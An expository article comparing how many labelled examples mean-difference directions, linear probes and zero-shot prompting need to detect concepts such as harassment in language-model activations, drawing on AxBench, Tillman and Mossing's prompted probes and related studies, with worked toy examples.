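# How many examples concept detectors need: mean-difference directions, linear probes and prompting compared

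## The three detectors and how their examples are counted

A concept detector is a procedure for determining whether a text contains a given concept, such as harassment, dishonesty or a high-stakes situation. Some detectors take the text itself as input, while others take the numbers that a language model computes as it processes the text. Companies that run language models can use detectors to monitor conversations in bulk, and researchers use them to study what a model represents internally.

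Three kinds of concept detector are common, and they require different inputs. Prompting a language model requires a description of the concept, a mean-difference direction requires two sets of texts, and a linear probe requires a labelled set on which to fit a classifier. The usual advice is to use prompting when there are no examples, a mean-difference direction when there are a handful, and a linear probe when there are more. Whether that advice is right depends on how fast each detector improves with data and on what counts as data, which varies considerably between published comparisons.

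### Activations and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them, called the token's activation at that layer. A model computes these activations anyway when it answers users, so *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which monitored the model Llama-3.3-70B, treats them as requiring no extra computation.

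An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a direction is an arrow in that space. An activation's score against a direction is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. The activation (6, 3) scored against the direction (3, 1) gives 6 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 21. A high score means the activation lies far along the arrow.

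All of this is useful only if concepts line up with directions, which has to be tested. The evidence for truth is fairly good. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed simple statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to LLaMA-2 models. They swapped activations between true and false statements to find which ones affected the model's true-or-false output, and chose those at the closing punctuation mark, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When they plotted these activations along the two axes of greatest variation, the true statements separated from the false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, interpreted later probing studies as showing the same effect and reproduced it in a one-layer toy model.

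A direction found on one kind of text may still fail on another. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions, so a detector built on the first kind would tend to rank the second kind backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds shared a direction.

A text has many tokens, so a detector must also pool them into one score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tried the mean, the maximum, the last token and a weighted sum in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

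### Three detectors on four messages

Suppose someone wants to detect harassment and has four short messages. The activations below are invented and have two numbers each, so the arithmetic can be done by hand.

| Message | Harassing? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep posting and I will find your house." | yes | (6, 3) |
| "Keep posting and I will find you a publisher." | no | (1, 2) |
| "Everyone here wishes you would leave." | yes | (4, 1) |
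| "Everyone here wishes you would stay." | no | (3, 0) |

*Zero-shot prompting* uses nothing from this table. The builder writes an instruction, such as "Rate from 0 to 2 how clearly this message harasses the person it addresses", and sends it to a language model with each new message. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, used a similar 0-to-2 rating as its prompting baseline.

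The *mean-difference direction* needs both groups of messages, and computing it takes two averages and a subtraction, with no search. The harassing activations average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (2, 1), so subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (3, 1). Scored against this direction, the harassing messages get 21 and 13 and the harmless ones 5 and 9, so any threshold between 9 and 13 separates the groups.

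A *linear probe* starts from the same activations and labels, but its weights are fitted, usually by logistic regression, to reproduce the labels as well as possible. On these four messages, with no penalty on large weights, the fitted direction approaches (1, 1) instead of (3, 1). Marks and Tegmark explain that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest points on either side. Here the nearest points are (4, 1) and (3, 0), which differ by (1, 1). So the two messages hardest to tell apart determine the probe's direction, while the mean difference gives all four messages equal weight. The probe's scores are 9 and 5 for the harassing messages and 3 and 3 for the harmless ones.

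Some detectors combine prompting with a linear probe. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a *prompted probe*, which is a linear probe on the activations a model produces after a prompt describes the monitoring task.

The mean-difference direction has several names in the literature. Wu and colleagues call it "DiffMean", and Marks and Tegmark call it a "mass-mean probe". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) calls it a linear probe, although it computes the direction by subtracting the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts. Anyone who collects results on "linear probes" therefore has to check how each paper computed its direction.

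The four messages also form two *contrastive pairs*, each made up of a positive and a negative text written to differ only in the concept. Pairing keeps other differences out of the comparison. If all the harassing messages concerned chess and all the harmless ones the weather, the mean difference would point partly from weather to chess, and a fitted probe could also learn to rely on the topic. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) uses contrastive pairs in its test sets. For the concept of following an instruction, each pair shares the user's message and differs only in the assistant's final reply, so a probe that has learned only the topic cannot tell the two texts apart. Many training sets are not paired; Wu and colleagues, for example, drew their negatives independently of the positives.

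### AUROC and the learning curve

Scores on the training messages are weak evidence of how well the detector works, since the builder used those messages to make it. Here are five new messages, again with invented activations and ratings.

| New message | Harassing? | Activation | Mean difference (3, 1) | Probe (1, 1) | Prompt rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete your account or I will make you." | yes | (7, 2) | 23 | 9 | 2 |
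| "Funny how nobody ever invites you." | yes | (2, 5) | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| "I will destroy you at tennis tonight." | no | (3, 3) | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| "Nobody invited the wasps to this picnic." | no | (1, 7) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| "See you at practice on Friday." | no | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Two harassing and three harmless messages make six pairs of one harassing and one harmless message. The mean difference orders five of them correctly. Its one mistake is to score the harmless tennis message (12) above the harassing remark about invitations (11). Its *AUROC* is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe also gets 5/6, but its mistake involves the message about wasps. The prompt's coarse rating gives the tennis message and the remark about invitations the same score. A tie counts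 as half, so the prompt gets 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Six pairs are too few for these differences to mean anything.

AUROC requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales. It does not measure how many false alarms a particular threshold would raise where harassment is rare.

A *learning curve* plots a detector's test accuracy against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, recommend averaging over many different training sets at each size, because a single small set can give unusually high or low accuracy. They add that one should ideally retune the method's settings at each size too, because the best settings for ten examples may work poorly for a thousand.

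Checkervarty gives a real case, with linear probes trained on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models, using several resampled training sets at each size. With data from one of these models, a probe for high-stakes situations had an AUROC of 0.79 at 10 examples, 0.91 at 80 and 0.93 at 590. A probe for instruction following, with data from the same model, also had 0.93 at 590 examples, but only 0.59 at 10 and 0.72 at 80.

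The same thing happens between methods, where it matters more. One method can lead at small training sizes and another at large ones, so a ranking measured at one size may reverse at another. Viering and Loog warn that a single summary number cannot capture this. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) also collects cases in which more data makes a method worse. Checkervarty found that a probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590 when the conversations came from a generator given only the definition of instruction following.

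*Sample efficiency* is the number of examples that a method needs to reach a stated accuracy on a stated test set. It depends on both the accuracy target and the test set. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained probes on 90, 225, 450, 675 and 900 labelled examples for six models. The smallest of these sizes that reached an AUROC of 0.90 was 225 for Qwen3-4B and 450 for Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen3-1.7B did not reach it even with all 900. For an AUROC of 0.88, the smallest size was 90 for Qwen3-4B, 225 for Llama-3.1-8B and 450 for Qwen3-1.7B.

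For the test set, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when prompted. This makes sense for testing the probe rather than the model's knowledge, but the results do not carry over to unfiltered emails.

### What counts as an example

Each text counts as one example, however many tokens it has. Training texts in Wu and colleagues run to roughly a hundred tokens, so an average over 72 positive texts covers thousands of activations. But the tokens of one text share its topic and style, so these activations amount to far fewer independent examples. A contrastive pair is two texts, so ten pairs count as twenty examples.

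Positives and negatives need separate counts, because one kind is usually harder to collect than the other. For spam detection, Tyagi and Heimersheim trained on between 1 and 10 spam emails together with 1,750 ordinary ones. Describing the largest of these training sets as either "10 examples" or "1,760 examples" would obscure that split.

Wu and colleagues used 72 positives and 72 negatives per concept but shared the negatives across concepts, so each training collection for 500 concepts held about 36,200 texts instead of the 72,000 that separate sets would have needed. Adding one more concept to such a collection would take only 72 new texts. Texts written by a language model count as well, though it helps to say that they are generated, because 144 of them cost Wu and colleagues less than a cent.

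Labelled texts used to choose the layer, the strength of a penalty, when to stop training or the wording of a prompt count as examples used to build the detector, even if they never enter the training set. This is the counting rule that papers break most often. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that the builder could have trained on those validation examples, so a fair comparison gives each method the same total number of training and validation examples.

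They also measured how much such choices matter for prompts. The standard methods for choosing among up to 16 wordings, given only five labelled examples, closed 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average wording and the best one. Finding the best wording took a larger held-out set.

By this standard, several of the small example counts reported for probes are too low. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking performance on separate labelled sets of 1,908 conversations for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following. The high-stakes probe "trained on 10 examples" therefore also used 1,908 others. This probably has little effect on comparisons between training sizes, since the separate set was the same at every size, but it makes the results at the smallest sizes a poor forecast for someone who has only ten labelled examples.

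Wu and colleagues tuned the probe's learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of passes over the data on ten labelled concepts that overlap the 500 they report. The mean-difference direction has no such training settings to tune. Tyagi and Heimersheim held out no validation set in their main results, arguing that someone with a handful of positives could not spare any. However, for one of their models on the spam task, they used a layer that an earlier study had found best for its own probes. It is hard to say how many examples a borrowed setting like this should add to the count. The labels used to choose it came from other tasks, and a builder with a new concept can reuse it without labelling more examples, so it seems fair to note such settings but leave those labels out of the count.

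The "zero" in zero-shot prompting is the number of training labels for the concept. The language model has still learned from a huge amount of text, which surely includes insults, threats and arguments about what harassment is, and its developers have usually tuned it further on human judgements. The two activation methods also benefit from this kind of training, since their activations come from such a model.

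Prompting also counts as needing zero examples only if nobody uses labelled messages to tune the prompt. Someone who tries ten wordings on 200 labelled messages and keeps the best has built a detector with 200 examples, and so has someone who uses those messages to choose a cut-off for the rating. For all three methods, the count excludes labels used only to measure the finished detector. Somebody still has to supply those labels, because a prompt can run without them but nobody can tell how often it is wrong.

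## The three methods compared at one training size

AxBench (Wu et al., ICML 2025) is the main direct comparison of prompting, mean differences and linear probes. It tests all three methods on the same concepts and texts, and trains the mean difference and the probe on the same 144 labelled texts per concept. At that size, the mean difference and the probe tie, and prompting does slightly worse. AxBench tests no other training size for these methods, so it doesn't show how their performance changes with the number of examples.

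### How the benchmark works

The concepts come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to break activations into thousands of separate features. A language model describes each feature in a phrase, and AxBench uses these phrases as its concepts. Examples are "references to debugging processes and tools" and "biographical information about a person". Many concern a text's topic or form, unlike dishonesty or a high-stakes situation.

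Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with a set of 500 concepts for each layer. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive training texts, and Gemma wrote the negatives that the concepts share. *MetaSteer* (2026), a later paper that uses the same data, reports 216 of these negatives, 72 each for ordinary text, code and mathematics.

Each concept has about 72 test texts, half of them positive. The test set also contains a few hard negatives, which are texts on a related topic that avoid the concept. For a concept about the data format JSON, a hard negative might be code that manipulates data structures without referring to JSON. No detector is trained on hard negatives. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used a ten-concept version of the benchmark with 36 positives, 36 random negatives and 2 to 8 hard negatives per concept.

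### The scores by model and layer

Each column of the table gives the mean AUROC over 500 concepts. The table includes two reference methods, a bag-of-words classifier and LAT. The bag-of-words classifier learns from the words in the labelled texts, ignoring their order, and uses no activations. LAT takes differences between pairs of activations, without using the labels, and uses the main axis along which those differences vary.

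| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| LAT | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |

The average scores of the mean difference and the probe differ by 0.002, and Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two methods. The order changes from column to column. The mean difference scores higher than the probe in two columns, the same in one and lower in the last. Prompting scores 0.038 below the mean difference in the first column and 0.022 above it in the last, where prompting has the highest score in the table.

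Differences between columns don't show the effect of layer alone, because the concepts and texts also differ in difficulty. The prompted model reads only the text, so Gemma's layers can't affect its score, yet that score varies from 0.910 to 0.943 across columns. Within the 9B model, the mean difference's score drops from 0.955 to 0.921, but both the layer and the concepts change, and the table can't separate their effects. Comparisons down a column are safer, since all the methods there are tested on the same texts.

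For a single concept, with 36 positives and 36 negatives, an AUROC of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03 by the usual approximation, so the gaps between the top three methods are well within the noise. Averaging over 500 concepts removes most of that noise, but it also hides differences between concepts. The probe could do better on half of them and the mean difference on the other half, and the averages would look the same.

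LAT's low score shows why labels are useful. LAT and the mean difference both produce a single direction from the same kind of activations, but LAT looks for the largest variation among texts, which often has little to do with the concept. The mean difference uses the labels to find the variation related to the concept.

### What a tie at 144 examples leaves open

Someone choosing a detector wants to know the crossover, which is the training size at which the probe starts to outperform the mean difference. A tie at one size doesn't show where the crossover is. The AUROCs below are invented. In all three cases, the probe's AUROC is within 0.002 of the mean difference's at 144 examples.

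| Training examples | 10 | 40 | 144 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.942 | 0.945 |
| Probe, crossover before 40 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| Probe, crossover at 144 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.942 | 0.970 |
| Probe, crossover after 144 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.940 | 0.960 |

In the first case, the probe overtakes the mean difference early, and then both level off so close together that a test at 144 examples wouldn't separate them. In the other two, the probe is still improving at 144 while the mean difference has nearly leveled off. With 20 examples, the mean difference is the better choice in all three cases. With 1,000, using the probe gains almost nothing in the first case and 0.025 in the second. The two curves might also stay together at every size and never cross. The AxBench results are compatible with all four possibilities, so any reason to expect a fitted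 probe to pull ahead with more labels has to come from other experiments.

The AxBench paper varies the amount of training data in one experiment, using between 6 and 144 examples for ten concepts, with three random seeds. The experiment covers only ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model towards it. (Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, so that the concept appears in its output.) At the full 144 examples, ReFT-r1 averages 0.938 as a detector, close to the mean difference and the probe. But its learning curve doesn't show how those two methods perform with fewer examples. The mean difference subtracts two averages, the probe is a logistic regression, and ReFT-r1 is trained partly on text generation, so their scores can be similar at 144 examples and very different at smaller training sizes.

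*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing experiment, but it measures steering rather than detection. Yang, Jiang and colleagues took concepts from AxBench and had another language model write 72 new contrastive pairs for each. They compared 23 methods, including the mean difference and the linear probe, at training sizes of 6, 12, 36, 72 and 144 examples. The methods differed sharply in how much of their full-data steering performance they recovered from fewer examples.

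Steering results are a poor guide to detection. In AxBench, the mean difference and the probe are practically equal as detectors, but the steering leaderboard in the Wu and colleagues repository gives them average scores of 0.239 and 0.098 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 2. A direction can rank texts well and still have little effect when added to a model's activations. The steering tests also use different material. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that AxBench draws its mathematical training instructions from sets such as GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and its steering test instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. The same paper scores several kinds of steering direction as detectors on Gemma-2, but it compares training objectives without varying the number of examples.

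Balasubramanian and Feizi tested detection with a smaller training set. A language-model agent wrote 25 minimal-pair sentences per concept, and the mean difference computed from them had an AUROC of 0.892 over ten concepts, on Gemma-2-9B at layer 31. The AxBench figure for that model and layer, with 144 examples, is 0.921. The gap of 0.029 can't be attributed to the number of examples, because the concepts differ, and so do the length, style and authorship of the training texts.

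### How much of the task is word spotting

In AxBench, a bag-of-words classifier, which uses no language model and ignores word order, averages 0.914, only 0.028 below the best activation method. It beats prompting at layer 20 of the 2B model. Particular words are therefore probably enough to detect many of these concepts. For example, a text about debugging will usually contain "bug", "error" or "breakpoint".

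Hard negatives should catch detectors that rely on such words, but there are too few of them to change the average much. The ten-concept version has 768 test texts: 360 positives, 360 random negatives and 48 hard negatives, which make up 12 percent of all negatives. With this mix, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 against random negatives and 0.50 (chance) against hard ones would still score about 0.915 overall, almost exactly the bag-of-words average. The bag-of-words classifier may do better than chance on hard negatives, but its overall score would be about the same if it didn't.

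Balasubramanian and Feizi scored hard negatives separately when comparing their mean difference with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation. Against all negatives, the mean difference scored 0.892 and the oracle 0.877. Against hard negatives alone, they scored 0.856 and 0.756, so the gap grew from 0.015 to 0.10. The hard-negative scores are rough because there were only 48 hard negatives in total. The near-tie between the three detectors in AxBench could hide similar differences, in either direction.

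Authorship is a second possible shortcut. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negatives, so the two classes differ in author as well as concept. As with the chess and weather messages, both activation methods can pick up this difference, and so can a bag of words. Averaging over hundreds of concepts doesn't cancel it out, because the same two models wrote the texts for all of them. Prompting can't learn this shortcut because it uses no training texts. A builder who collects positives from one source and negatives from another will have the same problem, and 144 examples are plenty for a detector to learn the difference between the sources.

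### The prompted judge and the pooling of tokens

GPT-4o-mini also did the prompted detection. This helps prompting in one respect, because the model presumably interprets each concept's description the same way as when it wrote the positive texts. But prompting's score comes from one small model from 2024, so it is little evidence of how a stronger model would do.

The rating scale may have cost prompting something too. With only three possible ratings, many pairs of a positive and a negative text must tie, and each tie earns only half credit. Wu and colleagues did not test how much this mattered, but an invented example gives an idea of the size:

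| Rating | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 31 |

These 72 texts make 1,296 pairs. The positive text has the higher rating in 1,135 of them and ties in 141, which gives an AUROC of (1,135 + 70.5) / 1,296, or 0.930. This is about the same as prompting's average score. If a finer scale broke the ties and put 61 percent of the tied pairs in the right order, prompting would reach 0.942 and match the mean difference. At 75 percent, it would be ahead with 0.957. The ties alone could therefore account for prompting's third place, and the published results don't rule this out. The model's probabilities for the three ratings would give a finer score with no extra labels, if the builder can access them.

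The AxBench paper is inconsistent about how the two activation methods pool token scores. Its formula for detection takes the maximum over tokens, but its account of the experiment describes an average. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a 100-token text has five tokens on the concept, each scoring 10, and the rest score 0. Its maximum is 10 and its mean is 0.5. A text without the concept that has one stray token at 11 and the rest at 0 would rank above it by maximum but below it by mean. If every token in the text without the concept scored 1, the opposite would happen. Reproducing the AxBench scores therefore requires checking which rule the code applies. Bag of words and prompting do not depend on this rule, so it affects how far the activation methods lead them.

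### One positive in a hundred

Half of the texts in the main test are positive, a far higher share than in most monitoring. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a hundred negatives for every positive, and measured F1 instead of AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that the detector flags).

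Suppose a detector flags 27 of 36 positives and 1 percent of negatives. With 36 negatives, it raises fewer than one false alarm on average, and its F1 is about 0.85. With 3,600 negatives, it raises 36 false alarms, so more than half of its flags are wrong and its F1 drops to 0.55. Its AUROC would be the same in both tests.

The order of the methods hardly changed when positives were rarer in the test set, which is some evidence that the AUROC ranking isn't an artefact of balanced test sets. But Wu and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise F1, which requires labelled data with the same share of positives. A builder who has to guess the threshold will get a lower F1, and the drop may differ between methods. Each detector was also trained on 72 positives, so we can't infer from this test how the methods compare when positives are scarce in training.

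### Using the labels only to choose a detector

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses the 144 labels differently on the same benchmark. The method first divides a model's activations into regions without any labels. It streams activations from a large body of text, and each one joins the region of the nearest stored activation or, if none is close enough, starts a new region. Rumbelow then uses the labels to choose one region for each concept, scoring the 144 training texts by their similarity to every region and keeping the region with the highest training AUROC.

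With 5,796 regions to choose from, this reached a mean AUROC of 0.937 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 20. The comparable AxBench results, for the same model and layer, are 0.946 for both the mean difference and the probe, 0.931 for bag of words and 0.921 for prompting. Rumbelow tried five dictionary sizes and two ways of representing each region, and 0.937 is the best of the ten results. The others range from 0.832 to 0.930. Someone with a new concept would have to pick one of these settings in advance, so the best result slightly overstates how well the method would work for them.

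AxBench reports a similar pair of results for sparse autoencoders. Using the feature whose description supplied the concept, with no labels, gives 0.755 in the same column. Using the 144 labels to search for the best feature raises this to 0.911. Labels therefore help a lot even when they are used only to select a feature from an existing list. Once the labels have been used for selection, computing a direction from them adds only 0.009 over Rumbelow's best result, on a test where word counts alone already reach 0.931.

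Wu and colleagues also tried to do without labels for the new concept. They trained a network to turn a concept's description into a ReFT-r1 direction, using directions they had already learned for other concepts. The generated directions had mean AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.965 in the two settings reported. The method still needs the labelled texts behind those earlier directions, but only once, to train the network. Each further concept then needs only a description.

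## No labelled examples: asking a language model, then adding labels

The prompting score in AxBench may well understate how well prompting can work without labels. The practical problem is to judge how well a language model can detect a concept from its description alone, and how many labels a probe needs to do better.

### Turning a definition into a score

The simplest detector of this kind consists of a definition, the text itself and a question that the model must answer with "Yes" or "No". The builder could take the answer at face value, but that discards how close the decision was. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their total. Both answers share the same total, so it cancels in the difference of their logarithms:

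log p(Yes) − log p(No) = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

This difference is the score. Suppose a model gives these logits for the two messages that tied at 1 on the 0-to-2 scale. For the harmless tennis message, "Yes" gets 14.2 and "No" gets 15.9, so the score is −1.7. For the harassing remark about invitations, "Yes" gets 15.1 and "No" gets 14.6, so the score is +0.5. This breaks the tie without any labelled examples. If a provider doesn't reveal logits, the builder can ask the same question several times with random sampling and use the share of "Yes" answers, but this costs more and brings back some ties.

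A score above zero means that the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No", but zero may still be a bad cut-off. A model biased towards "Yes" can rank every text correctly and still raise many false alarms at zero. Unlabelled traffic is enough to estimate how often each cut-off would raise a flag, but estimating how many of those flags are right requires labels.

### Why no labels are needed, and when that fails

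The method works because the model has already learned what words like "harassment" mean. Its answers seem to depend even more on the word than on the accompanying definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party manifestos. They shuffled the definitions, so that a label such as "rally" was paired with the definition of another category, and checked whether the model's answers matched the label or the definition.

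Mistral-7B, a small open model, mostly did not follow the new definitions. Averaged over ten shuffles, its answers matched the original meaning of the label for 56 percent of the protest reports and the new definition for 11 percent. The figures were 30 and 3 percent for the manifestos, and 21 and 13 percent for political violence, with most other answers matching neither. A larger model might follow definitions better, but a careful definition won't necessarily override a familiar label.

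This causes problems when the labels follow a private convention. RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents, has a category called "budget" that includes requests for campaign contributions and check stubs. A model that knows only the ordinary meaning of "budget" will reject a check stub and be marked wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts to separate knowledge of ordinary meanings from knowledge of the convention. One prompt lists only the category names, another adds dictionary definitions, and the third adds definitions based on what the annotators put in each category. If only the third helps, the model knew what the words ordinarily mean but not how the benchmark uses them.

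A definition helps most when a concept's name leaves its boundaries vague. In the political violence data, the categories depend partly on who attacked whom. Mishra and colleagues found that adding the full codebook for this data raised weighted F1 (the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by category frequency) from 0.449 to 0.548 for Mistral-7B and from 0.591 to 0.704 for Llama-3.3-70B. For the protest reports, whose labels include plain words like "rally" and "march", the codebook lowered both models' scores by about 0.01.

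Other concepts have no common name. Speech therapists who assess people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, count "correct information units", which are roughly the words that tell the listener something accurate and relevant. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) reports zero-shot F1 scores of only 0.620, 0.549 and 0.385 for three small models. The rule for what counts is technical, and few texts outside the clinical literature use the term.

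A builder can catch some of these problems before labelling anything. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes giving the model a definition copied from the codebook and checking whether it returns the matching label, then doing the same with the codebook's own examples. A model that fails these tests won't handle harder texts. Two further tests, which need labelled texts, replace the label names with uninformative ones or swap them. The drop in accuracy shows how much of a prompt's performance comes from the names.

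### What a few labelled examples add to a prompt

The first way to use a few labelled examples is to put them in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Tillman and Mossing tried this with GPT-4o, adding 1 to 32 random examples with their correct answers. They saw no benefit, and for harassment and violence more examples tended to make the detector worse. They suggest that the examples gave the model little useful information, or that the prompts grew too long, since each of these passages runs to hundreds of tokens.

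In the aphasia task, by contrast, worked examples raised F1 from 0.620 to 0.817 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.549 to 0.776 for Mistral-7B and from 0.385 to 0.782 for Qwen2.5-7B. A fixed set of examples did as well as one selected for each part of the transcript. The results probably differ because GPT-4o could already recognise harassment, while the small models had to learn the scoring rule from the examples. This is a guess, since the models also differ in size.

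The choice of examples in the prompt also matters. In all 12 of Mishra and colleagues' comparisons, random examples lowered F1. Examples similar to the text being classified helped a lot on two of the three tasks. With the 20 most similar training texts in the prompt, Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774 on political violence, and with 8 it rose from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos. But a simple vote among the labels of those same texts, without using the model, recovered 74 to 93 percent of the gain. Finding the most similar texts also requires the whole labelled training set, so the method needs more labelled examples than the 8 or 20 in the prompt.

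A model can also learn a convention from examples when a definition fails to convey it. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match the shuffled definitions, the models followed the new scheme much more often. If the labels depart from ordinary usage, a builder should therefore show the model some cases where the two differ.

A few labels can also be used to test the wording of the prompt. Ten labelled texts, five of each kind, are enough to reveal a prompt that fails completely, for instance because the model refuses to answer, but too few to identify the best of several decent wordings. By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.9 measured on ten such texts has a standard error of about 0.11, far more than the likely difference between two sensible prompts. This fits Perez, Kiela and Cho's finding that five labelled examples recover only part of the gain from choosing a better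 wording.

### Prompted probes: asking first, then fitting

Labels can also be used to train a probe. Someone without labels can ask a language model to write labelled texts, as Checkervarty did from a definition and one contrastive example. In either case, the probe can use activations from the text alone or activations recorded after asking the model being probed about the concept.

Tillman and Mossing wrote two templates for asking the model about a concept before applying a probe. The *prefix-plus-suffix* template asks the model to evaluate whether a passage contains, say, violence, then gives the passage, then asks again. The *suffix-only* template gives the passage, then the whole instruction. With either template, the probe reads the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer.

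The order matters because an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point. With a prefix, the question can affect the activations throughout the passage, so the model has to process the passage again for every concept. With the suffix-only template, it processes the passage once and adds a short question for each concept. Suppose a 1,000-token conversation is checked for ten concepts, with a 40-token instruction for each. The prefix-plus-suffix template requires processing 10 × 1,040 = 10,400 tokens, and the suffix-only template 1,000 + 10 × 40 = 1,400. Tillman and Mossing found that the suffix-only template improved the probe almost as much, and they used it for their main probe results. A plain probe requires even less processing because it adds no tokens.

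Tillman and Mossing hypothesize that asking first reduces the labels a probe needs by strengthening the relevant information in the activation, but they didn't test this mechanism. At the end of an ordinary message, the model is about to write a reply, and the activation there reflects the topic, the tone, the language and what might come next. Harassment may be a faint direction among thousands, and with ten examples many irrelevant directions will separate the two classes by luck. After a question about whether the passage contains harassment, the next token depends on the answer, so information about harassment should be much stronger at that position.

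There is also a simple algebraic link between the prompt and the probe. A logit is the dot product of the model's final activation *h* (after a rescaling step) with a fixed list of weights for that token. Writing *w* for these weights gives

logit(Yes) − logit(No) = (*w*(Yes) − *w*(No)) · *h*

So the zero-shot score is a linear detector whose direction comes from the model's training on language. A prompted probe has the same form but learns its direction from labels. This lets it correct the model where the annotators follow a different rule, such as counting banter between friends as harmless. But the probe has to find a useful direction from scratch, so with very few labels it may do worse than the model's zero-shot answer. In practice the two differ slightly in form as well, because Tillman and Mossing's probe reads a layer about three quarters of the way through the model rather than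 the final layer.

### Probes against zero-shot answers on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing compared these detectors on four tasks, all with the same snapshot of GPT-4o.

| Task | Texts | Source of the labels | Test positives | Test negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | OpenAI moderation passages | Experts | 149 | 373 |
| Violence | OpenAI moderation passages | Experts | 222 | 300 |
| Correctness of an answer | GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions | A language model with the answer key | 1,013 | 1,017 |
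| Sentiment | Film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | The published dataset | 871 | 835 |

The plots show AUROC against the number of positives in the training set, with the zero-shot score as a flat line. The training sets were balanced, so 50 positives mean 100 labelled examples. 80 percent of each dataset was used for training. If the split preserved the share of harassing passages, about 600 of them were available for training, so the harassment curve ends at roughly 1,200 labelled examples.

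Three probes were compared with the zero-shot answer. The plain probe and the prompted probe were logistic regressions on the last token's activation. The third used a sparse autoencoder with 512,000 features. This probe took each feature's highest value in the passage, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

The prompted probe used labels most efficiently. It beat the plain probe, especially when there were few examples, and was about level with the autoencoder probe when there was plenty of data. All three probes could beat the zero-shot answer given enough labels. Tillman and Mossing plot these results as curves but don't state the training size at which any crossover occurs, so the paper is better evidence for the order of the methods than for a particular number of labels.

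The probes' largest lead over the zero-shot answer was on SimpleQA, perhaps because a model asked to check its own wrong answer will often approve it. The choice of questions could also explain the lead. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong, so every answer to a question had the same label. A probe could therefore score well by learning which kinds of question GPT-4o tends to get wrong, even though no question appears in both the training and the test set.

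On sentiment, unlike the other tasks, the autoencoder probe did worse than the other two probes when labels were few. It improved when it used only the last token. Tillman and Mossing think the last token already summarises a review's sentiment, so taking the maximum over all tokens mostly adds noise.

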